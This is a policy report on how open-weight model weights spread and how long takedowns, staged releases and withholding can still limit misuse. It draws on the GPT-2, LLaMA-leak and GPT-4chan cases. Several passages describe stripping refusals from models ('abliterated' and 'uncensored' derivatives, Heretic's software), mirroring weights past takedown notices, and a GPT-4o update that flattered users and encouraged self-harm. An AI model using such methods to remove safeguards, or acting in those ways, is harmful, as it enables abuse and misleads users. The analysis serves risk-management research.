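# How fast open-weight AI models spread, and how long interventions against misuse still work

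## What an intervention window is and how the spread of weights is measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls who has them, what people do with them or which version they use. Developers, hosting sites and governments can try to limit misuse by withholding the files before release or removing them afterward. These actions achieve less when many people already have the model or can easily get it, or a similar one, elsewhere. The intervention window is the time, before or after release, in which an action can still prevent a meaningful share of misuse. Its length depends on who is seeking the model, since a takedown that stops a hobbyist may delay a well-funded group by a few hours at most.

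### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers in it. Training adjusts them little by little until the outputs become useful. The largest open models of 2026 have more than two trillion weights. The code that does the arithmetic is mostly generic and public, so nearly everything expensive about a model is in its weights, which are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model with no connection to its maker. Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

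Most developers publish their files on a hub, a public site that hosts models. The main one is Hugging Face. A hub can stop serving a file, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran only on its own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

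Developers have little more control over the safeguards that ship with a model than over the files themselves. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and a user with the weights can leave them out. Refusals learned in training are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistance can only make the work more onerous. They see more promise in keeping whole scientific fields out of the training data, since a model that never learned a subject has less to recover. Such measures are part of every copy, while the effect of anything else a developer can do depends on timing.

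### From announcement to harm

A typical release goes through seven steps. The developer announces the model. It then offers hosted access, running the model on its own servers and taking users' requests over the internet. Next it makes the weights public. People copy the files to their own machines, company storage and other hubs. Some of them make derivatives, which are models built from another model's weights by further training, merging, compression or adding an adapter (a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour). A given actor gets the model working for a particular task, on hardware that can run it. In some cases harm follows, perhaps months later. The order can vary. A leak begins with the copying step, and some developers announce a model and publish its weights on the same day.

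The third step cannot be reversed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places forms of access on a scale from internal use to fully open release, with the dividing line where weights become public. Once they are public, the developer can no longer update its filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the model down.

The steps after publication also take time, and people outside the developer do most of the work. Many users want a compressed file in the GGUF format, which runs on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short digest of Hugging Face's summer survey, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's own team had published only 54 of them, so the other 28,477 would stay up if Alibaba withdrew its own.

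The same community also produces safeguard-removed derivatives, which are altered so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. In autumn 2026, the trending page of *Models*, Hugging Face's live catalogue, listed a large DeepSeek model last changed eleven days earlier. It also listed a version labelled "uncensored", last changed ten days earlier, and another labelled "abliterated", after a technique that cancels the internal pattern behind refusals. The altered versions were therefore drawing attention at the same time as the original. These dates do not establish the exact gap between the releases, because the catalogue gives the latest change rather than the first upload.

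### Ways to intervene

A takedown removes files from a hub, or obliges others to remove them. Because the weights are already public by then, it affects only people who have not yet downloaded them. In a staged release, the developer offers smaller versions, limited access or hosted access before publishing the full weights. Casper and colleagues value the time before full release because the developer can observe unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans while it still holds the only copy.

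A defender-first window is a narrower kind of delay, in which selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, get the model before the public does. It protects people only to the extent that those defenders finish repairs before the public release. A replacement version is a set of new weights that corrects or supersedes earlier ones, and is the closest equivalent to a software patch. But existing copies stay the same until their owners download the new files, and owners who want the old behaviour have a reason not to.

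The most restrictive option is not to release the weights at all. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised this as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

### How much an intervention averts

Comparing such different actions takes a common measure. The one used here is this report's own bookkeeping and not a result from the literature. It needs two quantities, both for one kind of user at a time. Reach, F(t), is the share of the eventual users who already have the model at time t. Leak-through, m, is the share of the later users who get it anyway after the intervention, from a mirror (a copy on another site) or by way of a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them roughly the same capability. Then:

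share of later access averted = (1 − F(t)) × (1 − m)

The first factor is the share of users the intervention can still affect, and the second is the fraction of those users it stops. Suppose a hub removes a model when 20 of its 100 eventual users already have it, so that F = 0.2. If m = 0.75, 60 of the remaining 80 find a mirror or a substitute and 20 go without. The intervention averts 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, or a fifth of all eventual access.

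If the hub in this example had acted before anyone downloaded the model, with the same leak-through, it would have averted 0.25 instead of 0.2. If it had acted no faster but halved the leak-through to 0.375, it would have averted 0.5. In general, each extra point of reach reduces averted access by (1 − m) points, so delay does more harm where mirrors and substitutes are scarce.

The rule counts users rather than damage, assumes that people who have the model keep it, and treats m as fixed, although mirrors multiply over time. It also counts a user who finds a substitute after four months as a full failure, even though four months may have been enough to repair the software that user meant to attack. This is tolerable for a takedown or a replacement version. But in a staged release or a defender-first window, everyone eventually gets the weights, so what matters is how much access the delay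 prevents, and a proper analysis has to include how fast defenders work.

Leak-through also depends on the task. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives results from DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which two open-weight models from different companies, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, each solved 69% of the tasks. A user who lost access to one could switch to the other for that kind of work and notice little difference. In a test of scientific work, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the open models scored below 10%, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A user who lost access to GPT-6 Astra would have found no substitute among those open models.

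Open substitutes for closed models tend to arrive within months. The same survey puts the lag of leading open models at two to five months on a composite ranking, and Mozilla estimates about four. Casper and colleagues still used estimates of six to twelve months. These figures are averages over general ability, and the science scores suggest they may not apply to every dangerous skill.

The other quantity is reach, which for new products often follows an S-shaped curve. The number of users grows slowly at first, then quickly as news, tools and imitation bring in more people, and finally levels off near a ceiling when most of those who will ever want the product have it. An intervention does the most good during the slow early stretch and almost none near the ceiling. It is doubtful that open-weight models have much of an early stretch. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported that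 engagement with a model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If new users arrive fastest in the first days, the curve starts steep and then flattens, without the slow early stretch. The discussion of DeepSeek-R1 tests this against real adoption records.

### Casual and capable misusers

An average over all users hides the people who matter most for the gravest harms. Zhang proposes describing a possible attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. These are meant to make developers state whom they have in mind when they test a model before release, but they work equally well for distinguishing two kinds of misuser after release.

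A casual misuser ranks low on most of them. He takes what a search turns up, needs a file that runs on the computer he has, and gives up or settles for something weaker if the link is dead. His leak-through may be well below 1, and the adoption curve is the right measure for people like him. Casual misuse can still do grave harm in total. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This kind of harm grows with the number of people who have a working copy.

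A capable misuser can search several hubs, rent hardware, retrain a model that refuses, and wait. For him m is close to 1, and when m = 1 the averted share is zero whatever the value of F. A takedown on the first day, when reach is near zero, would do no better than one after a year. An intervention can keep the model from him only before the first lasting copy exists, meaning a copy that others can find and that neither the developer nor the hub can remove. After that, only a lack of hardware, skill or motive can stop him, and the intervention doesn't change any of these.

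Where one success is enough for a disaster, a takedown is less likely to prevent it as the number of capable actors grows. Suppose, generously, that a takedown has an even chance of stopping each of ten capable actors, independently of the others. It would stop five on average, but the chance of stopping all ten is about one in a thousand. Estimating when most users will have a model therefore may not show when the first capable misuser will have it.

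### What a download count records

Nearly everything known about how widely models spread comes from hubs such as Hugging Face, which record requests for files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 leading open language models, defines a download as any web request to the location where Hugging Face stores the model files, including requests from scripts. Download counts are therefore not counts of users, since one person may make hundreds of requests and one request may supply a company with thousands of employees.

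Repeated downloads inflate the count. Software projects run automatic tests many times a day, and each run may download a small model again. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues attributed the continuing popularity of some old models to such tests. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads the small model OPT-125M for its tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. They used Hugging Face's internal records, which count at most one download of each model per user per day, and for most of their analysis they ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

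The cleaned data contain 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over five years. By comparison, The AI Wire reports that the public download counter for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model with 5,156 likes that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, rose by 1.55 billion in the first seven months of 2026.

Other flaws make the count too low. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud services and large firms store a model once and serve it from their own copy, and that traffic through other hubs, such as the Chinese ModelScope, is not counted. Hugging Face began to record downloads only in June 2020, so its data miss the release of GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert and Brand's series begins in November 2023 and joins two sources in mid-2025, only the first of which was cleaned of unexplained spikes. Their total is also uncertain, since they give over 3 billion downloads up to March 2026 in one place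 and 2.04 billion in another. Only the lower figure matches the sum of their regional counts.

For the intervention window, the direction of these errors matters more than their size. The download-based estimate of F(t) is the number of downloads so far divided by the expected final total. Automated requests that accumulate over the years inflate the final total, so early reach looks smaller than it was and the window looks longer. Uncounted copies that pass through private storage or other hubs may have the same effect. In the other direction, many early downloaders are only curious and never run the model, so early downloads overstate working use. Hubs also can't identify which visitors are misusers, so F(t) for misusers has to be inferred from the behaviour of everyone else.

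Derivatives are even harder to count, because their makers declare the parentage themselves. Lambert and Brand follow the usual method of reading a tag in which the uploader names the base model. They then drop simple format conversions and derivatives with five or fewer downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, assembled family trees from these tags and from model cards, the descriptions that accompany the files. It found that the cards become shorter and more formulaic in later generations, and that licences drift towards permissive terms, often in breach of the parent model's licence. Uploaders who ignore the licence are probably less likely to fill in the tag carefully, and derivatives that are never uploaded do not appear in the data.

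Differences in definition alone can double a figure. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while Hugging Face's summer survey counted 151,448, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba also claims over 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion in 2026. Hugging Face's own derivative counts are consistent with each other. Its summer survey, as quoted by Constellation Research, found that Qwen gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day. Four months at that pace would bring the total to about 175,000, and the autumn survey counted more than 170,000.

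### Scale and concentration

Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 3 million public models on its hub in its autumn survey, published on 30 November, and the live catalogue showed 3,192,960. Users created about 2 million new repositories (project folders for models, datasets or small applications) in the first ten months of the year, 凤凰网 reports. In September, roughly one in seven new repositories came from the client software of an AI agent, so copying and repackaging no longer depend on a person having time to do them.

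Few of these models are downloaded often. In the summer survey, 1.5% of model repositories, about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in total, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report. Downloads are concentrated even among the most popular models. Of the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

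Downloads are less concentrated in cleaned data, but still strongly so. In the records that Longpre and colleagues used, 2,875 models made up 49.6% of downloads between 2020 and 2025. The spring survey by Hugging Face gives that share as belonging to the top 200 models, apparently because the sample consisted of the top 200 of each week. Estimates of how many models have at least 200 downloads also conflict. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 by August 2025, whereas the summer survey implies only about 430,000 a year later. Lifetime counts do not fall, so the two must count downloads differently or cover different repositories.

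On either count, concentration helps an intervention against casual misuse. Most people download a model from one of a few well-known pages, so a hub that removes those pages hinders nearly all of them. Removal does little against a capable misuser, who needs only one copy and can use one from a repository with a dozen downloads, among three million others, just as well as one from the site's most popular page.

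## GPT-2, 2019: a nine-month staged release

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI, then a small research lab, announced on 14 February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI released a much smaller version immediately, then two intermediate sizes, and finally the full model 264 days after the announcement. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls this the standard example of using time as a policy tool, and argues that such a delay affects only people who have no other way to get the capability. In 2019, other ways to get it appeared well before the delay ended.

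### The schedule and its purpose

In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It did not yet promise to release larger models, only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, OpenAI announced that it would release the family in steps, and released the second size. It released the third on 20 August with a six-month review, *GPT-2* (2019), and the full model on 5 November, the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

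| Date in 2019 | Days since announcement | Weights | Share of full size | Mean credibility of its news stories (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 0 | 124 million | 8% | not tested |
| May | 76–106 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 187 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 264 | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could reproduce the model. It expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that the lab also hoped to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI watch how people used a small version before deciding on a larger one. One reason OpenAI gave for the May release was that many others could already train a system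 of similar ability.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, people able to build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored teams. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mainly for spam and phishing, but the team saw no one writing code for it. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and those involved showed little understanding of machine learning. This monitoring could not cover the top tier. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to tracking such groups, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

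OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs identified the smallest model's output with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when the model was limited to the 40 most likely next words. Accuracy fell to 76% when GPT-2 was trained further on Amazon reviews. By November, OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95% of the time on text from the full model.

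OpenAI thought a working detection system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. When synthetic posts are rare, a less accurate detector can flag mostly human ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are synthetic, and a detector classifies 95% of posts of either kind correctly. It flags 950 synthetic posts and 49,950 human ones, so fewer than 2% of the posts it flags are synthetic. At 99.99% accuracy, about 91% would be.

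Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied how credible people found GPT-2's writing. In an early survey using hand-picked samples, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. They later tested 300 unselected stories from each of the three larger models, with 200 readers per model. Each reader rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity. The mean score rose by 0.65 points from the model with 355 million weights to the one with 774 million, but by only 0.19 points from there to the full model, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to release the full model.

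That inference is open to question because every story continued the first sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and because a propagandist would choose the best outputs rather than average ones. The full model did slightly better at the top end, with 19 of 200 readers giving its story full marks on all three counts, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model.

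Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2 on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. Each copy reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of its sources. Grover, an existing detector, missed most of the generated text but almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. The forum monitoring found nobody doing the same outside the laboratory.

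### The replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did most of his work on a full-size copy of GPT-2 in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and cost him €600–800. Google lent him its AI chips, which would have been the expensive part, for free through a programme for researchers. The main training run took about a week. Leahy said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

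His copy was far weaker than the original. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.7 and Leahy's model 43.8; on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, they scored 8.6 and 109.5. In his *Addendum*, he wrote that his copy might be less dangerous than the smallest official model, even though he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. After talking with OpenAI and others, he still decided not to publish it, partly because someone might have used its weights as a shortcut to a better model. However, he had already released a working model slightly larger than OpenAI's second-smallest.

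A closer copy appeared on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, had no experience with language models. They adapted the public code of Grover, which generates text as well as detecting it, and rebuilt the training data from links shared on Reddit. *OpenGPT-2* put the cost of the computing, which Google again donated, at about $50,000. It reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and anyone could download the weights. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told WIRED that the published figures suggested a slightly less powerful model, though no one had had time to test it properly.

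Gokaslan and Cohen's case for this release was based partly on OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI had reported in August that the 774-million-parameter model was roughly as good as the full one at writing fake news, and the two concluded that their copy could add little danger. They had also tried to consult OpenAI beforehand, but the researcher they wrote to never answered.

By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had privately replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. That number should be treated with caution, because the groups' results are not public and Leahy's failure showed that a replica of the right size can be a poor substitute.

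### How much of the 264 days was real delay

For someone who could only download a finished model, the delay lasted at most 189 days. For the remaining 75 days, 28% of the total, OpenAI withheld the official weights even though a near-equivalent was already public. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

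Even 189 days overstates the delay for some misusers. A spammer who needed only the 355-million-parameter model could get it in May, and one who wanted convincing news stories could get nearly the full capability from OpenAI itself on 20 August. But many people could not use raw weights on the day they were released. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes making a model available from making it accessible, which also takes computing power and an interface that non-specialists can use. In May 2019, a developer named Adam King provided such an interface with Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the newly released sizes.

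A group with machine-learning skill and access to large computers waited only as long as it took to train its own copy. At least some groups had done so by August, possibly months earlier. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication*, an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, cites the Brown project as proof that a bad actor with the same skill and computing could have trained a copy too. How long a state agency waited is unknown. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers.

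The delay also applied to researchers. Four institutions studied the larger models under agreements that took extensive negotiation, while most others could use only the public sizes. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples per setting from each of the four models so that researchers could work on detection without the weights.

### The criticism of the time

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academics in the field were mostly hostile. They saw nothing special in the model and suspected that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought. *How to Share Dangerous AI* also records the scientific complaint that nobody could check the results by repeating them without the code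 and the training details.

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued more specifically that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than replication, because large generators were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's later tests count against that claim about generators. Its 95%-accurate detector was built on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and RoBERTa consistently outperformed a GPT-2 of equal capacity. But detectors trained on small models' text did worse on large models' text, so defenders still needed samples from the full model, which they had from May.

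The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging did little for a model so easy to copy but set a useful precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, responded similarly, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that someone had to create them where none existed.

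Five years later, Clark was more critical. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he wrote that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list of feared misuses. He also suspected that the slow release had provoked people to replicate GPT-2 to prove the lab wrong. If so, the delay itself increased leak-through. An immediate release would not necessarily have been safer, because fewer people would have copied GPT-2 mainly because everyone could have had the original.

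### What the missing misuse shows

By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The delay may have worked, the model may have been of little use to attackers, or attackers may have been out of sight. Nobody was seen abusing the 355-million-parameter model after May, or the near-equivalents of the full model in the 75 days after 22 August, when withholding the full model could no longer have been the obstacle. So lack of access was probably not what held back people who plan in public. This is weak evidence, because 75 days is a short time to build and run a campaign, and groups that leave no public trace could have misused the models unseen.

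Later events favour the explanation that GPT-2 was too weak and too awkward to use. Clark reports that every misuse on the list eventually happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. He attributes the rise in abuse to simple interfaces such as ChatGPT's, and thinks OpenAI was wrong to assume that attackers would be as skilled and well funded as it was. On this account, OpenAI identified the right harms but misjudged when they would come, so it delayed a model that few attackers wanted.

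### Reach and leak-through

GPT-2 is a rare case in which a developer held reach, F, at almost zero for months. On 4 November, only OpenAI, its partners and the private replicators had a full-size model that predated the Brown release, and the public did not have the official weights. When F = 0, the averted share is 1 − m, and by then m was close to 1 for anyone willing to use OpenGPT-2. If OpenAI had never published the full model, it would therefore have prevented very little. For casual users, m had risen from near zero to near one within a week in August, so an estimate made in July would have been badly out of date by September.

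Over a longer period, falling costs push m upward for everyone. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a halving every eight months. Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 anyone could retrain the smallest version in an hour and a half. In 2019, though, Google's willingness to provide free computing mattered more than falling costs.

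Solaiman and colleagues report that before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other labs would publish something similar, and that afterwards it was largely unable to learn how far replication efforts had got. A developer that stages a release has to guess how soon someone else will release similar weights.

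## LLaMA, 2023: a leak within days and the takedown notices that followed

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It restricted access less than OpenAI had for the larger GPT-2 models, which OpenAI shared with only a few partners before their release. Outsiders could apply for LLaMA's weights, and Meta sent approved applicants a download link. A week after the announcement, someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

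The models had about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight model outscored GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on most language tests. Meta's licence allowed only non-commercial research, and the company reviewed applications from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. Meta had not trained the models to refuse harmful requests, so control over access was the main safeguard.

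### The first three weeks

| Date in 2023 | Days since the leak | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −7 | Meta announces LLaMA and takes applications |
| 3 March | 0 | A torrent of the weights appears on 4chan |
| 4–5 March | 1–2 | Meta cuts off a leaked download link, and a mirror replaces it; a copy appears on Hugging Face |
| 6 March | 3 | Meta sends a takedown notice to Hugging Face |
| 10 March | 7 | llama.cpp runs LLaMA on ordinary computers |
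| 13 March | 10 | Stanford researchers announce Alpaca, an instruction-tuned derivative |
| 20–21 March | 17–18 | Meta sends a notice to GitHub, which disables 403 repositories |

A torrent shares a file by having each downloader pass pieces on to others, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon circulating, and that someone had asked Meta to link to one of them from its own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

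Shawn Presser, an independent developer who posts as shawwn, was downloading the torrent when he found that the leaker had accidentally included his own download link from Meta. The link still worked and was faster than the torrent, and Presser published a script that used it. Meta disabled the link within about two hours, at around 2 a.m. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put the files on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing data, which removed the usual cost of distributing such large files. He assumed that thousands of people then downloaded the models through his script.

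The complete set was 235 gigabytes. In the notes to his script, shawwn reported that the download took 98 minutes, compared with about six hours for the torrent.

The largest model normally required eight A100s, specialised Nvidia processors that few hobbyists could get. By the morning of 5 March, one user had it running on a single rented A100 for $1.50 an hour. He stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed, usually with little loss of quality. Another user, quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, had loaded the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what the best gaming cards of the time offered.

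Good results took a few days longer. Early users complained that LLaMA wrote badly. Presser traced the problem to Meta's sample code, whose settings for choosing the next word let the model repeat itself endlessly. He published better settings by 7 March, four days after the leak. A skilled user could have made the same fix on the first day.

On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA without a powerful graphics processor. The project later introduced the GGUF format. Mondaq reports that users ran the 13-billion-weight model on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory.

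LLaMA could only continue a text, so users had to phrase a request as the opening of a document. On 6 March, Presser predicted that someone would turn it into a private equivalent of ChatGPT within two years. Stanford researchers released Alpaca a week later. For less than $600 in total, they had generated 52,000 examples of instructions and answers with an OpenAI model and trained the smallest LLaMA on them. Alpaca was much weaker than ChatGPT, but it followed instructions and could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

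Stanford withheld Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta, and soon closed its public demo over costs and safety concerns. But it had published its method and data, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could make a similar model. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

### Why the gate failed

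Meta's approval process depended on every recipient keeping the files private. If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of leaking them, then:

chance of no leak = (1 − p)^n

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model (p = 0.1%), the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To reduce that to 5%, Meta would have needed recipients who each had only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of leaking. OpenAI's agreements for GPT-2 look much safer because they covered only four institutions. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak was about 0.4%.

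The formula leaves out time. If 1,000 recipients each had a 0.1% chance of leaking per week (about 5% per year), the first leak would be expected after about a week. One leak is too little evidence to estimate the rate well, but it suggests that Meta had either many recipients or some unreliable ones. Better vetting lowers p, as does a credible threat of punishment, which may deter many recipients at once. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its records. If so, the leaker either did not know the risk or did not care, and identifying them would not have recovered the files.

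After the leak, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged to Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the company's strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

### What the notices removed

Hugging Face lists Meta's notice under 6 March, three days after the leak. It posted the complaint publicly on an affected repository, under the title *Legal issue(s)*, and asked both sides to comment. The uploader offered to cooperate, then pointed readers to two other copies on the same site. Hugging Face complied with Meta's request, but other copies remained.

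One of them came from an account called decapoda-research. The edit history preserved in baffo32's *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (2023) shows that the account first uploaded the smallest LLaMA on 5 March and posted an improved version on 8 March, two days after Meta's notice. The copy was still available on the hub on 30 May, 85 days after the notice, when another user duplicated it to create linhvu's *decapoda-research-llama-7b-hf* (2023).

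Other uploaders relied on disclaimers. On the page for *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, the uploader offered to delete the files if they broke a policy. On another, *llama 7b*, the uploader told visitors to use the copy only if Meta had approved them and they had lost their own. Only one of the fifteen notices in Hugging Face's index from June 2022 to July 2024 is from Meta, so the company apparently did not keep pursuing new copies there.

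The second notice affected far more pages but removed no weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to disable Presser's repository, which contained the download script, and alleged that most of its forks (copies made by other users) infringed Meta's rights in the same way. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories the next day. That made the script harder to find but did not affect the torrents. Both notices relied on Meta's claim to own copyright in the weights, which was legally untested.

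There is little sign that use shrank after the takedown notices. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that LLaMA was among the ten most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023. Some of that demand may have been for Llama 2, which Meta had officially released in July, and automated downloads inflate such rankings. Still, the original LLaMA should have been less popular if a notice had seriously restricted access to it. Interest did eventually fade, and the copy at *llama 7b* recorded only ten downloads in a month, but by then much better models were freely available.

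Meta has continued to use legal notices. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes one sent to Heretic, a project that makes software for removing models' refusals. Heretic responded by deleting the altered Llama models from every repository it controlled. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, it also set up a mirror on a German site and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single host.

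### GPT-4chan: a hub acts on its own judgement

Hugging Face had faced a similar problem nine months earlier, though no copyright owner had asked for removal. On 3 June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a researcher who makes videos about AI, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. Bots running the model had already posted over 30,000 messages on the board.

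Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the release, its chief executive criticised the model but proposed keeping it available with stronger warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Users objected that people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Hugging Face first restricted access and soon blocked the model completely. By then, The Gradient reported, people had downloaded it over 1,400 times, and several people had posted copies elsewhere.

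The block on GPT-4chan probably stopped more casual users than Meta's takedown notices for LLaMA did. GPT-4chan was mainly a curiosity, and many people who found a dead link had little reason to look further. A determined user could find a mirror or train GPT-J on the same public data, though the original project had taken about three months. The number of people who used the mirrors is unknown, so this comparison rests on a judgement about users' motives.

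Hugging Face also missed a better opportunity to act before publication. Kilcher had contacted the company in advance, but its tool for restricting access was not ready. One of its employees later said the company should probably have asked him to wait. With a short delay, it could have restricted access before the first download.

### From a gate to open release

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They criticised the safeguards on LLaMA's release as minimal and asked how Meta had assessed the risks beforehand and what it had done since to limit abuse.

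On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 on more open terms, which let most companies use the weights commercially. It also released versions trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, and a policy listing prohibited uses. These measures addressed some of the worry about safeguards, but far more people could now get the weights, remove the refusals and ignore the policy. Military and criminal users later built on Llama models.

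The leak may have encouraged Meta to release model weights openly in 2023, since it had shown the demand for LLaMA and how weak Meta's limits on access were, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want developers using its models. It released the weights of its main Llama models until 2025. In April 2026 it replaced Llama in its own chatbots with Muse Spark, which it offers to developers as a hosted service. It then returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Willison (2026) welcomed for its permissive licence.

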